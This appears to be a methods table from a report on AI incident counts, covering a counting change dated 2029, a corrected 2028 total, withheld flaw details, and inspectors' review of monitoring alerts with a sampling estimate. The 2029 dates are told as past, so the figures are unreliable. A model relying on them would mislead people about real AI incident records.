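| Method change | The office began to count incidents during safety tests on 1 January 2029. Under the old rule the total would be six, against five in 2028. |
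| Correction | The office first published a total of four for 2028. One developer reported a fifth incident late. |
| Withheld | Developers' names, and technical details of two flaws until the developers have fixed them. The office has not withheld or rounded any incident count. |
| Who checked | Inspectors with access to developers' raw logs read all 412 alerts that monitoring systems had graded as serious, and found one unreported incident, now in the total. They also read a random 1,500 of the 6,000 lesser alerts and found none. If more than ten of the lesser alerts had concealed an incident, the sample would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The inspectors could not examine contractors' systems. |
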